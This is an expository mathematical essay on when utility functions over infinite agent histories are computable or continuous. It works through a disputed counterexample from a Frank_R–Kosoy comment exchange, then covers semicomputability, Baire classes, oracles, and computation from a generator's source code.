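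If U is continuous, it has a finite table for each of the errors 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. We can write these tables one after another on the oracle tape. Given e, the program finds a table that is accurate enough, reads the required number of symbols from the history and prints the matching entry. For the utility with the weights k_n, it is enough to write k_0, k_1, k_2, … on the tape. Conversely, a utility computed with an oracle is continuous by the original proof, because two runs on histories that agree at every position read also use the same oracle tape and so print the same output.

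Pauly and Ziegler (2011), in *Relative Computability and Uniform Continuity of Relations*, derive the same equivalence for functions on the real numbers from 0 to 1, using polynomials instead of tables. Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on that interval as closely as we like, so the oracle tape can list increasingly close approximations with rational coefficients. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* states a version for functions between infinite sequences. It contrasts these with functions on finite strings, each of which is computable with some oracle because the tape can list all its values. There are uncountably many histories, so no tape could list a value for each one.

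No oracle, therefore, makes the button utility computable, not even one that solves the halting problem. With such an oracle we could determine whether any given program halts, but a history need not come from a program. The oracle's tape is fixed before the history is chosen, and a single tape can't record, for every possible history, whether a 1 appears later. Pauly and Ziegler report that the equivalence led the logician Dana Scott to treat continuity as an approximation to computability.

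If a continuous utility has a weakest oracle that suffices to compute it, we can use that oracle to measure how far the utility is from being computable. For the sum with the weights k_n, that oracle is the halting problem, because it suffices and any other oracle that suffices must also solve it. But Miller proved in *Degrees of Unsolvability of Continuous Functions* that some continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 have no weakest oracle. For any oracle that computes such a function, another oracle also computes it but can't recover everything in the first.

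## A proposed counterexample, and a test that shows why it fails

Vanessa Kosoy states the theorem in passing in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, under Direction 17 of its open research directions. There she proposes a way to measure how far a policy (a rule for choosing actions) behaves like an agent with a goal. A policy scores higher if it is good at maximizing some utility function, and lower if that function is complicated. A function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so only computable utility functions qualify. Kosoy writes, "Notice that such a function is automatically continuous", but gives no proof.

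In a comment on the post, which also appears in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, Frank_R proposed a utility function that was meant to be computable but discontinuous. Frank_R had already raised doubts about a conjecture in the same Direction, and Kosoy had agreed that it was false as stated. This time Kosoy replied that the function was not computable. Frank_R accepted this and wrote out a proof of Kosoy's original statement. The mistake behind the counterexample is easy to make.

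### The function with the symbol 2

The histories use the symbols 0, 1 and 2. Counting positions from 1, as the comment does, the function is

U(s) = s_1/4 + s_2/8 + s_3/16 + … if s contains no 2,
U(s) = 3/4 if s contains a 2 anywhere.

Without a 2, the utility ranges from 0 for 0000… to 1/2 for 1111…. A single 2, however late, makes it 3/4.

Frank_R was right that this function is discontinuous. If we put a 2 after a million zeros, the new history agrees with 0000… on its first million symbols, but its utility is 3/4 instead of 0. The function is also discontinuous at every other history without a 2, because that history has utility at most 1/2, while histories as close to it as we like have utility 3/4. This function is therefore discontinuous at uncountably many histories, whereas the button utility is discontinuous at only one binary history.

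Frank_R argues that U is not continuous, using the set of histories with utility strictly between 0 and 1/2. This set contains every history of 0s and 1s except 0000… and 1111…. If U were continuous, the set would be open, so each history in it would have some finite initial part that guarantees membership. No initial part guarantees this, because a 2 can always come next.

The counterexample fails because U is not computable. Suppose a program approximates U to within e = 1/4 on every history. Given 0000…, it halts after reading at most the first m symbols, for some m, and prints a number between −1/4 and 1/4. Given the history that has m zeros, then a 2, then zeros forever, the program reads the same zeros and prints the same number. But the utility of this history is 3/4, so the number must be between 1/2 and 1. No number lies in both ranges, so no such program exists.

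Kosoy's reply uses the same two histories but sets e = 1/2, which is too large. She considers a program that prints 0 on 0000…, but an error of up to 1/2 would also let the program print 3/8 for every history without reading a symbol, since every value of U is within 3/8 of that number. The argument works only for e ≤ 3/8. Her conclusion still holds, because a computable utility needs a program that works for every e.

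Frank_R's proof of the theorem contains a related slip, already noted in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. The proof bounds the difference between the two utilities by ε, but the bound should be 2ε.

Frank_R and Kosoy also began with different definitions. Frank_R asked only that for each e there be some program that works for all histories, whereas Kosoy requires one program that takes e as an input. Kosoy points out that the function fails even the weaker requirement. The argument above shows this, since it uses only a program for e = 1/4.

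Before withdrawing the counterexample, Frank_R suggested adding continuity as a condition in Kosoy's theorems and argued that discounted utilities would satisfy it. The extra condition is unnecessary for computable utilities.

### The fooling test

The same argument applies to utility functions that don't involve the symbol 2. Suppose there are a history s and a number c > 0 such that, for every n, some history shares the first n symbols of s but has a utility that differs from U(s) by at least c. Then no program can approximate U to within c/2 on all histories.

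The reason is the same as in the proof of continuity. Any such program halts on s after reading at most the first m symbols, so it prints the same number for some history t that shares those symbols but whose utility differs from U(s) by at least c. No number is within c/2 of both utilities.

To apply the test, we look for a history s that we can alter as late as we like and still change the utility by at least some fixed c > 0. For Frank_R's function, s is 0000…, the alteration is a 2, and c is 3/4. Such an s and c exist exactly when U is discontinuous, so the test rules out all discontinuous utilities and only those. It cannot establish that a utility is computable, because some continuous utilities, such as the sum weighted by the halting problem, are uncomputable.

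A program that flips coins fails too. Suppose it halts with probability 1 on every history, and its answer is within c/2 of the utility with probability at least 0.9. For s, there is some m such that the program reads beyond the first m symbols with probability below 0.1. So with probability above 0.8, it reads only those symbols and prints a number within c/2 of U(s). If we run it with the same coin flips on a history t as above, it prints the same number, which is wrong for t. The program is therefore wrong on t with probability above 0.8, but we assumed that this probability is at most 0.1.

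### The button, "infinitely many" and the long-run average

For each of four utilities, the table gives the two histories that make a program fail. In every case, the program halts on s after reading at most m symbols.

| Utility | s | t | U(s) | U(t) | Error no program achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank_R's function | 0000… | m zeros, a 2, then zeros forever | 0 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Button | 0000… | m zeros, a 1, then zeros forever | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
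| Infinitely many 1s | 0000… | m zeros, then 1s forever | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Long-run average | 0000… | m zeros, then 1s forever | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

For any larger error, a program can print the midpoint of 0 and the highest utility without reading anything.

The button utility fails as before, because the agent can first press the button just after the program stops reading. A utility of 1 for never entering a fire and 0 for ever entering one fails for the same reason. Here s is a history in which the agent never enters a fire, and t is one in which it first enters a fire after the program has stopped reading.

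Kosoy observes that we can explain any policy by a contrived utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, and she wants her measure's complexity penalty to count against such explanations. The obvious function of this kind gives 1 to histories in which the agent always acts as the policy prescribes and 0 to all others. But if the agent has at least two actions, the test shows that no program can approximate this function. Let s be a history in which the agent always follows the policy, and let t be one that matches s until the program has stopped reading and then deviates from the policy. The contrived function qualifies as a candidate only if later deviations reduce utility by less. For a deterministic policy that a program can compute, we could give a history the utility 1 − 2^(−n) if the agent first deviates at step n, counting from 0, and 1 if it never does. The policy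 still gets the highest possible utility in every environment, and a program can approximate the function.

The next utility is 1 if the history contains infinitely many 1s, and 0 otherwise. It could describe a robot that must keep returning to a charging station, where each 1 records a visit. A single late 1 no longer shows that the program is wrong, because a history with only one 1 still has utility 0. To change the utility to 1, we have to let the 1s continue forever.

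This utility is also discontinuous at every history. For any m, we can keep the first m symbols of s and change the utility by continuing with 0s forever if s contains infinitely many 1s, or with 1s forever if it contains finitely many. A program for the button utility can stop with the exact answer as soon as it reads a 1, but here no finite initial part of any history rules out either answer.

For the long-run average, let each symbol be a reward of 0 or 1, and take the average of the first n rewards as n grows. These averages need not converge. Suppose a history has one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block double the last. The average is 1/3 at the end of every block of 0s and above 2/3 at the end of every block of 1s. To give every history a utility, we can use the lower limit, the lowest value that the averages keep coming arbitrarily close to. For this history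 it is 1/3.

Suppose the program reads 1,000 zeros and stops. If every later reward is 1, the average reaches 1/2 after another 1,000 steps and 0.99 after 99,000, and it converges to 1. No finite initial part of the sequence affects the limit, so however many rewards the program reads, every utility from 0 to 1 is still possible.

Discounting removes the problem because the discounted utility of m zeros followed by 1s forever is g^m, which shrinks towards 0 as m grows, so the fixed gap c that the test requires no longer exists. The closer g is to 1, the more slowly g^m shrinks. With g = 0.999, it first falls below 0.01 at m = 4,603. If we instead fix m and let g approach 1, the discounted utility approaches 1, which is the long-run average of that history.

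Frank_R noted that continuity could be a problem for studying agents that do not discount the future. Frank_R described continuity as roughly the condition that, for any ε, only finitely many events influence the utility by more than ε. If an event is what happens at one step, every continuous utility over a finite alphabet meets this condition. The long-run average and "infinitely many 1s" also meet it, because changing a single symbol does not affect either of them. But both are discontinuous, because changing all the symbols after any given step can change the utility from 0 to 1.

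### Why the function looked computable

A natural way to estimate Frank_R's function while reading a history is to add up the terms so far until a 2 appears, then switch to 3/4 and stay there. These estimates never decrease, and they converge to the right value for every history, so the function is lower semicomputable, a weaker property than computability that allows jumps.

For a history that begins 101100002, the estimate is 0.25 after the first symbol and 0.34375 after the fourth, and it stays there through the eighth. If no 2 ever appears, the remaining terms together can add at most 1/512. A program that relied on this bound to stop after the eighth symbol and report an error below 0.002 would be wrong, because the ninth symbol is a 2, which makes the utility 0.75, about 0.41 above the estimate.

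For each history, the estimates stay within e of the utility after finitely many symbols, but how many are needed depends on symbols that the program has not yet read. For 0000… the estimate is exact from the start. For a history with m zeros followed by a 2, it is wrong by 3/4 until the program has read m + 1 symbols. The program cannot distinguish these histories while it is reading zeros, so no stopping rule can guarantee an accurate estimate for all of them. With a discounted utility, the program can bound the effect of all later symbols without reading them.

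Each half of the definition is easy to compute separately. Applying the sum s_1/4 + s_2/8 + … to every history over {0, 1, 2} would give utilities from 0 to 1, and the first n symbols would determine each utility to within 2^(−n). A program can output the constant 3/4 without reading any symbols. The difficulty is choosing between the sum and the constant, because a program can confirm that a 2 has appeared but not that one never will.

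A definition by cases like this one can still give a computable utility if the choice of case matters less the later the deciding symbol comes. The earlier button utility with a delay penalty is an example, because a first press that comes late enough is worth almost nothing.

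## Weaker kinds of computation that allow jumps

The running estimates for Frank_R's function converge to the right utility on every history, but no program can bound the current estimate's error. If we require only convergence, with no error bound, some discontinuous utilities become computable in this weaker sense. Which ones depends on whether the estimates may only rise, only fall, or do both.

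### Estimates that only rise

A utility function U is lower semicomputable if some program produces estimates of U(h) that never decrease and converge to U(h). The program computes each estimate in a run that halts, so the estimate depends on only finitely many symbols of h. This makes U lower semicontinuous, so a sequence that shares a long enough prefix with h can have utility far above U(h) but not far below it.

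Take a history h and a margin d > 0. Since the estimates converge to U(h), the kth estimate is above U(h) − d for some k. Let m be the furthest position the program reads before it prints that estimate. Any history t that agrees with h up to position m gets the same kth estimate. Later estimates for t never fall below this one, and they converge to U(t), so U(t) > U(h) − d. Such an m exists for every d > 0, which means U is lower semicontinuous at h.

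The proof allows nearby histories to have much higher utilities. For the button utility, the program prints 1 if there is a 1 among the first k symbols and 0 otherwise. These estimates never fall, yet the utility is 0 at 0000… and 1 at histories as close to it as we like. Frank_R's function is also lower semicomputable, but only because the switch to 3/4 always raises the utility. If a 2 fixed the utility at 1/4 instead, the function would not be lower semicomputable, because 1111… would still have utility 1/2 while histories as close to it as we like would have utility 1/4.

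Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which it pays to wait. If the agent first presses the button at step t, counting from 1, the utility is 1 − 1/t, and if it never presses, the utility is 0. The estimate is 0 until the press and exact afterwards, so this utility is lower semicomputable. It gets as close to 1 as we like without reaching it, so a lower semicomputable utility need not have a highest value. (One of their theorems infers that a lower semicomputable utility is continuous. Only lower semicontinuity follows, and their own example is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never presses.)

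*Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011) defines the same property with lists. For every rational number r, a program must list finite strings so that the histories with utility above r are exactly those that begin with a listed string. For the button utility and r = 1/2, the list 1, 01, 001, … works. Equivalently, a utility is lower semicomputable exactly when a program can generate a sequence of finite tables whose values never decrease and converge to the utility. Each table assigns a rational number to every string of some length N. For the button utility, the table for length N assigns 0 to the string of N zeros and 1 to every other string.

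Over a finite alphabet, a program can also approach from below the lowest utility still possible after a given string x. To confirm that this minimum is above r, it picks a rational number slightly larger than r and lists strings that guarantee a utility above that number, until finitely many of them cover every history that begins with x. By compactness this happens after finitely many steps if the minimum really is above r. (The program doesn't know in advance which slightly larger number will work, so it tries all of them in parallel.)

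According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), the least upper bound of infinitely many lower semicomputable functions is also lower semicomputable if a program can list the functions. So a utility equal to the least upper bound of the agent's rewards is lower semicomputable, and the rising estimate is the best reward so far.

A utility can be lower semicontinuous without being lower semicomputable. An example is the constant utility 1 − c, where c is the constant built from the halting problem. It is continuous because it is constant. But c is lower semicomputable, so it has computable rising estimates. If 1 − c had them too, they would give falling estimates of c, and c would be computable, which it is not.

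### Estimates that only fall

The estimates for an upper semicomputable utility never increase. U is upper semicomputable exactly when 1 − U is lower semicomputable, so everything above also holds with the directions reversed. Every such utility is therefore upper semicontinuous, which means that for any ε > 0, all histories close enough to h have utility at most U(h) + ε.

The standard example is a utility function that equals 1 if a forbidden act never occurs and 0 if it does. The program prints 1 until it reads the forbidden act and 0 from then on. The act could still occur after any finite number of steps, so the utility jumps downwards at every infinite history in which the act never occurs.

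Computer scientists who verify programs call a requirement of this kind a safety property. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, extend the idea from yes-or-no requirements to numerical ones. In one of their examples, a system receives and grants requests. The shortest response time so far can only fall as more requests come in, and the longest can only rise. They prove that a real-valued function on histories is safe in their sense exactly when it is upper semicontinuous. They also prove that it is both safe and "co-safe" (the mirror image of safe) exactly when it is uniformly continuous. Their definitions don't involve programs, so they also cover uncomputable functions.

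They also show how to make any function safe while raising its values as little as possible. Each history's new value is the limit of the highest values still possible after longer and longer initial parts of that history. For the button utility, this changes the value of only one binary history, 0000…, from 0 to 1. But every history then has utility 1, so the agent has no reason to press the button.

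### Estimates that move both ways

A utility is limit computable if some program's estimates converge to it, even if they move both up and down along the way. Every lower or upper semicomputable utility is limit computable, but some limit computable utilities are neither. One example is the utility that is 1 if the first 1 in the history is at an even position, 0 if it is at an odd position, and 1/2 if there is no 1. A program can print 1/2 until it reads a 1 and the correct value from then on, so its estimate changes at most once.

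At 0000… this utility jumps in both directions. Positions are counted from 0, so if a history starts with m zeros and then a 1, its first 1 is at position m. Its utility is therefore 1 if m is even and 0 if m is odd, and there are histories near 0000… with utilities well above and well below 1/2. We can write this utility as

U = 1/2 + E/2 − O/2,

where E is 1 if the first 1 is at an even position, O is 1 if it is at an odd position, and each is 0 otherwise. E and O are both lower semicomputable. In general, the difference of two lower semicomputable utilities is limit computable, because we can subtract one sequence of rising estimates from the other.

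Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare a program of this kind to an anytime algorithm. We can stop it at any time and get a preliminary answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is. They work with functions of finite strings. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since an ordinary program cannot approach anything beyond that level.

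A halting oracle can supply the missing error bound if it can answer questions about programs that read the history. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, we ask it whether a program that searches for a later estimate differing from the kth by more than e/2 would ever halt. Because the estimates converge, the answer is no for some k, and that estimate is within e/2 of the utility. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that no oracle makes the button utility computable, because there the oracle's tape was fixed before the history was chosen, whereas here the oracle's answers depend on the history.

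### Limits of continuous functions

For each k, the kth estimate is a continuous function of the history, because the program halts after reading finitely many symbols. The utility at each history is the limit of these estimates, so the utility function is a pointwise limit of continuous functions. Such functions make up Baire class 1, so limit computability allows only the jumps that functions in this class can have.

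The k needed can depend on the history. For the button utility, k must be large enough to include the first press, so no single k works for every history. If, for each error bound, a single k worked for all histories, the limit would be continuous.

Not every utility in Baire class 1 is limit computable, but each one is limit computable with a suitable oracle. Such a utility is the pointwise limit of a sequence of continuous functions. Over a finite alphabet, a finite table can approximate a continuous function to within any given error, so the oracle can list a table for the kth function that is accurate to within 1/k. On every input sequence, the values from these tables converge to the utility. Limit computability is thus related to Baire class 1 as computability is to continuity.

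*Effective Genericity and Differentiability* (Kuyper and Terwijn, 2013) studies the computable version of this class for functions on the interval from 0 to 1. Derivatives are an important source of examples. If f is computable and differentiable, its derivative at x is the limit of 2^n × (f(x + 2^(−n)) − f(x)), and a program can compute each term. The derivative may still be discontinuous. For example, the function that equals x² × sin(1/x²) for x > 0, and 0 at x = 0, has slope 0 at 0 but arbitrarily steep slopes arbitrarily close to 0.

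### "Infinitely many" needs two limits

The utility that rewards infinitely many 1s is not even limit computable. For any program that estimates it, we can build a history on which the estimates don't converge to the correct value.

We start the history with 1s. If the 1s continued forever, the utility would be 1, so at some stage the program would print an estimate above 2/3. We keep the symbols it has read by then and add a 1 to make sure the history grows. Then we continue with 0s. If the 0s continued forever, the utility would be 0, so at some later stage the estimate would be below 1/3. We keep the symbols read by then, add a 0, and switch back to 1s. Repeating this forever gives a single history on which the estimates are above 2/3 infinitely often and below 1/3 infinitely often, so they don't converge.

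An oracle tape would not help, since its contents would stay the same throughout the construction. The utility is therefore not in Baire class 1. This also follows from a theorem of Baire, which *On the Uniform Computational Content of Ramsey's Theorem* (2015) uses to separate problems that limits can solve from problems that they can't. The theorem implies that a Baire class 1 function on the space of histories is continuous at some history in every cylinder. "Infinitely many 1s" is discontinuous at every history, so it fails this condition. Frank_R's function is discontinuous at uncountably many histories but still meets the condition, because any finite string can continue with a 2, and the function is continuous at every history that contains a 2.

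Two nested limits are enough to compute "infinitely many 1s". For numbers n and m, let the estimate be 1 if the first m symbols contain at least n 1s, and 0 otherwise. With n fixed, the limit as m grows is 1 if the history contains at least n 1s, and 0 otherwise. The limit of these values as n grows is 1 if the history contains infinitely many 1s, and 0 otherwise. For a history with exactly three 1s, the inner limit is 1 for n = 1, 2 and 3 and 0 from n = 4 on, so the outer limit is 0. Reversing the limits would give 0 for every history, because with m fixed the estimate is 0 for every n above m.

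A pointwise limit of Baire class 1 functions belongs to Baire class 2, and *A new characterization of Baire class 1 functions* (2008) describes how further limits give higher classes. *The non-normal abyss in Kleene's computability theory* (2023) calls a function "effectively Baire 2" when it is given together with a double sequence of continuous functions like the one above.

The lower limit of average reward also needs two limits. One limit is not enough because the function is discontinuous at every history, since no finite initial part affects its value. In the double sequence, the estimate for n and m is the lowest of the averages over the first n, n + 1, … and m rewards. As m grows with n fixed, the estimate falls towards the greatest lower bound of all the averages from n on. As n grows, that bound rises towards the lower limit. In the earlier history with one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight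 0s and so on, the estimate for n = 7 is 5/7 at m = 7, 1/2 at m = 10 and 1/3 at m = 15, and it stays at 1/3 for all larger m.

The utility for "infinitely many 1s" is a falling limit of rising limits, while the lower limit of the averages is the reverse, a rising limit of falling limits. Boker and colleagues prove more generally that lower limits are least upper bounds of countably many upper semicontinuous functions, and upper limits are greatest lower bounds of countably many lower semicontinuous ones.

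Although both utilities belong to Baire class 2, questions about the average can be more complex. A history contains infinitely many 1s if, for every n, there is an m such that the first m symbols contain at least n of them. The lower limit of the averages is at least v if, for every margin, there is an n such that, for every m from n on, the average of the first m rewards is above v minus the margin. This second condition needs a third quantifier. The Borel hierarchy classifies sets of histories roughly by the number of alternating quantifiers needed to define them. Open and closed sets are on the first level, and countable unions and intersections lead to higher levels. *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (2024) places all threshold questions about long-run averages on the second or third level.

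The button question, whether a 1 ever appears, is in one sense the simplest discontinuous problem. Weihrauch reducibility compares problems by whether a solution to one lets a program solve another. *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis* (2017) states that, with a suitable oracle, the button question reduces to any discontinuous function between computable metric spaces. If a utility U is discontinuous at s, then for some c > 0 there are histories t_n that share the first n symbols of s but have utilities at least c away from U(s). The oracle tape holds U(s), s and all the t_n. Given a button history, the program copies s while the button history shows 0s, and switches to t_n if the first 1 comes at position n. Approximating the utility of the resulting history to within c/2 is then enough to answer the button question. Problems with several acceptable answers can be discontinuous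 yet easier than the button question. For these, *The Discontinuity Problem* (2020) identifies a different problem that characterizes what it calls effective discontinuity. *The computational content of multidimensional discontinuity* (2024) studies functions that are constant except for a single step along each dimension, and finds strict hierarchies of difficulty even among these.

### What an observer can conclude at a finite time

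Suppose an observer sees only the estimates and knows which way they can move. If the estimates can only rise and the current one is 0.6, the utility is at least 0.6, but the observer knows no upper bound except 1, which holds for every history. If they can only fall, the utility is at most 0.6, and the observer knows no lower bound except 0. If they can move both ways, the observer can't rule out any value, even if the estimate has stayed at 0.6 for a million steps.

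An observer who reads the history and knows the utility function can sometimes conclude more. In the example with even and odd positions, the first 1 determines the utility, but until then 0, 1/2 and 1 all remain possible. Boker and colleagues call such an observer a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that reads one symbol at a time and keeps track of every value still possible. For an upper semicontinuous utility, the monitor eventually rules out any false claim that the utility is at least v. It may never confirm a true one, because however long the agent has avoided the forbidden act, it could still commit it.

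Ruling out values one at a time is weaker than finding a bound. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a press at step t gives utility 1 − 1/t. If the agent never presses, the monitor can eventually rule out each particular value above 0. It can rule out 0.9 after ten steps, for instance, and values not of the form 1 − 1/t are impossible from the start. But it can never rule out a utility of at least 0.9, because a later press would make the utility that high.

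When rewards are 0 or 1, the monitor never rules out any value from 0 to 1 for the lower limit of average reward. It also never rules out either value of "infinitely many 1s". Boker and colleagues make the same point about average response time, where every nonnegative number and infinity always remain possible.

The table gives the most demanding kind of computation that each example meets.

| Utility | Continuous? | Semicontinuous? | Kind of computation |
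|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utility, with computable discount factor and rewards | Yes | Lower and upper | Computable |
| Constant c from the halting problem | Yes | Lower and upper | Lower semicomputable |
| Button utility | No | Lower only | Lower semicomputable |
| Frank_R's function | No | Lower only | Lower semicomputable |
| Forbidden act never occurs | No | Upper only | Upper semicomputable |
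| First 1 at an even or odd position | No | Neither | Limit computable |
| Infinitely many 1s | No, at any history | Neither | Two nested limits |
| Lower limit of average reward | No, at any history | Neither | Two nested limits |

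## Giving the program a different input: fewer histories, source code, or another description

Limit computability admits some discontinuous utilities because it weakens the requirement on the program's output. We can instead keep the original requirement, that the program halt and print a number within e of the utility, and change the input. The program might need to handle only some histories, or it might receive source code that generates the history, or it might read the history in a different notation. In each case a utility can be both computable and discontinuous, though the senses of these words differ between cases.

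### Leaving out one history

Suppose a binary history has utility 1 if its first 1 is at an even position, 0 if it is at an odd position, and 1/2 if it contains no 1. This function is only limit computable. If the history 0000… is excluded, every remaining history contains a 1, so a program can read until it finds the first one, output the exact utility and halt.

The function is also continuous on these histories, since the symbols up to the first 1 determine the utility. The earlier proof of continuity still works, because it only compares histories on which the program has to be right.

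But no value at 0000… makes the function continuous on all binary histories. Some histories arbitrarily close to 0000… have utility 0 and others have utility 1, so any number we assign is at least 1/2 away from one of these. The program runs forever on 0000…, so it doesn't compute the value we assign there. A program that halts on all histories but one is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, even if someone fills in the missing value afterwards.

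Removing just the all-zero history also destroys compactness. The strings 1, 01, 001, … together cover every remaining history, and we can't drop any of them, because each remaining history begins with exactly one of them. So no single reading depth is enough for every history. If the first 1 is at position n, the program reads n + 1 symbols.

Some utilities on this smaller set do extend to 0000…. One example is the button utility with a delay penalty, which is 2^(−n) if the first press is at position n. A program can compute a horizon for it, so it can find the right value for 0000… by the earlier method of reading far enough and replacing the rest of the history, this time with 1s. The same method extends any computable utility on the smaller set that has a computable horizon.

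The plain button utility is 1 everywhere on the smaller set. It would extend continuously to 0000… if we assigned 1 there, but its definition assigns 0.

### Source code in place of the history

A history is computable if some program, called its generator, prints its symbols one after another forever. The utility program can be given the source code of a generator instead of a tape with the history on it. It must then print a number within e of the utility, whichever generator of that history it receives.

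*A generalization of Markov's approach to the continuity problem for Type 1 computable functions* (Rauzy, 2023) traces this definition to Turing's 1937 paper and its correction. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) calls it the Markov model, after the leader of the Russian school that promoted it, and compares it with the history tape.

For computable histories, source code is at least as useful as the tape, because the utility program can run the code and read as many symbols as it needs. Source code might be more useful, because it determines the whole history from the start. Someone who reads a two-line program that prints 0 in an endless loop can see that it will never print a 1.

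Even so, no program can compute the button utility from source code. For any program i that takes no input, we can write a generator that runs program i one step at a time and prints a 0 after each step. If program i halts, the generator prints a 1 and then zeros forever. Its history contains a 1 exactly when program i halts, so a program that computed the button utility from source code could be used to solve the halting problem.

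*Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021) gives a general form of this argument and credits it to Markov. Let U be a utility that a program can compute from source code, and let s be a computable history. Suppose that for some c > 0, a program can find, given any n, a computable history t_n that shares the first n symbols of s but whose utility differs from U(s) by at least c. For any program i, we write a generator that prints s while i is running and switches to the remaining symbols of t_k if i halts at step k. We then approximate the utilities of this history and of s, each to within c/4. The two results differ by less than c/2 if i never halts and by more than c/2 if it does, so comparing them would again solve the halting problem.

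To conclude that U is continuous, we also need a program that finds suitable histories t_n. If U is discontinuous at s, such histories exist for some c, but perhaps no program can find them. Histories that end in zeros forever help because a program can list them all and can confirm, by approximating two utilities, that they differ by more than a given amount.

If we replace everything after the first j symbols of a computable history t with zeros, the utility of the altered history must converge to U(t) as j grows. Otherwise a program could search for altered histories whose utilities stay a fixed distance from U(t), and the argument above would apply at t. If U is discontinuous at s, there is a c > 0 such that, for every n, some computable t shares the first n symbols of s but has a utility at least c away from U(s). Replacing the symbols of t with zeros from a late enough point gives a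 history that ends in zeros, still shares those n symbols, and has a utility more than c/2 away from U(s). A program can find such a history for every n by searching, which again contradicts the unsolvability of the halting problem.

A utility that a program can compute from source code on every computable history is continuous on those histories. The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield theorem strengthens this. Given the source code of a generator and an error e, a program can also compute a length n such that every computable history sharing the first n symbols has a utility within e of the generated history's utility. Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield published the theorem in 1957 for sequences of natural numbers, and Tseitin independently proved a more general version in 1962. *Some results related to the continuity problem* (2016) presents it alongside an earlier theorem of Myhill and Shepherdson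 (1955) for partial functions, which correspond to generators that may stop printing. Hoyrup and Rojas explain that, for yes-or-no questions, the theorem means a machine that receives a program can do no better than run it.

The theorem fails if the utility program can use a halting oracle. To compute the button utility, the program uses the oracle to check whether a search for a 1 in the generator's output would ever halt. *Revising Type-2 Computation and Degrees of Discontinuity* makes the same point about the function that gives the sign of a real number. Every utility is computable from source code with some oracle, because there are only countably many generators and the oracle's tape can list an approximation for each generator and each allowed error. If the input is a history tape instead, no fixed oracle tape makes any discontinuous utility computable.

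### A discontinuous utility that source code makes computable

The proof of continuity used histories that end in zeros because a program can list them. If we allow fewer histories, there may still be some arbitrarily close to 0000… that no program can find. A construction that follows Richard Friedberg's 1958 work uses this possibility.

Let K(n) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number n and halts. This is the Kolmogorov complexity of n. It can be far smaller than the number of digits in n, since a short program can print 2^1000. We allow the history 0000…, and for n ≥ 1 we allow the history with n zeros, then a 1, then zeros forever, provided that

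K(n) ≥ log₂(n) − 1.

The utility is the button utility, so it is 0 for 0000… and 1 for every other allowed history.

Infinitely many n satisfy the condition. For any k ≥ 1, there are 2^k numbers from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1. The number of programs shorter than k bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1,

so at least one of those numbers has no program shorter than k bits. For that n, K(n) ≥ k, and log₂(n) − 1 is less than k. With k = 3, for instance, there are eight numbers from 8 to 15 and only seven programs of fewer than three bits. Every k gives at least one allowed n, so allowed histories with utility 1 come as close as we like to 0000…, and the utility is discontinuous there.

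Now suppose the utility program receives a generator of L bits for one of the allowed histories. If the history contains a 1, with n zeros before it, we can turn the generator into a program that prints n. We add instructions to run the generator, count the zeros before the first 1, and print the count. These instructions are the same for every generator, so they have a fixed length of c bits, and K(n) ≤ L + c. Combining this with the condition gives

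log₂(n) − 1 ≤ L + c, and so n ≤ 2^(L+c+1).

The program therefore runs the generator for 2^(L+c+1) + 1 symbols. If it finds a 1, it prints 1. If it finds only zeros, the history must be 0000…, so it prints 0. It halts on every generator of every allowed history and prints the exact utility, so the utility is computable from source code even though it is discontinuous.

A longer generator for 0000… makes the program read more symbols but doesn't change the answer. Even for a short generator, with L = 100 and c = 50, the program reads about 3 × 10^45 symbols. *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* avoids this growth by following the 1 with a block of n symbols that has no short description. The number of symbols to check then grows only in proportion to the length of the generator, and would be about 300 with comparable constants.

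A program that reads the history from a tape still fails the fooling test, because an allowed history can have its only 1 as late as we like.

The Markov argument doesn't apply because no program can list infinitely many of the allowed n. If one could, then for any m, a program of about log₂(m) bits plus a constant could print the first listed number n above 2^m. But that n would have K(n) ≥ log₂(n) − 1 > m − 1, which is impossible for large m because K(n) can't exceed the length of a program that prints n.

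For the same reason, nobody could check in general that a generator's history is allowed. Searching for a short program that prints n can show that a history is forbidden, but never that it is allowed. The utility program is correct only if someone has already excluded the forbidden histories. *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* leaves open exactly which sequences of histories converging to 0000… permit a discontinuous utility of this kind.

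### What source code reveals

The program above uses nothing from the generator's text except its length, so it would work just as well with the history on a tape and an upper bound on the length of the shortest generator. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that a real-valued utility on any set of computable histories is computable from source code exactly when it is computable from the tape together with any such upper bound. They also show that this equivalence fails for some functions whose outputs are more complicated objects than real numbers.

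Apart from a bound on its length, the source code is useless, even though a reader can learn a lot from a simple loop. The proof relies on generators that can refer to their own source code, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. Such a generator can copy one history while it simulates the program analysing it, then switch to a different history once that program has produced an output. The bound on length still helps because it leaves only finitely many alternatives to rule out.

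The tape and the bound are still not fully equivalent to a generator, because no program can reconstruct a generator from them. Hoyrup and Rojas prove this by another reduction from the halting problem. For each program i, let x_i be 0000… if program i never halts, and t zeros followed by 1s forever if it halts at step t. We can compute a bound that covers both x_i and 0000…. Given 0000… and this bound, a program that reconstructed generators would print a generator for 0000… after reading some finite number u of symbols. If program i halted at step u or later, x_i would also start with u zeros, so the reconstructing program would print the same generator for x_i, which would be wrong. Program i must therefore halt before step u or never halt, and we could find out which by running it for u steps.

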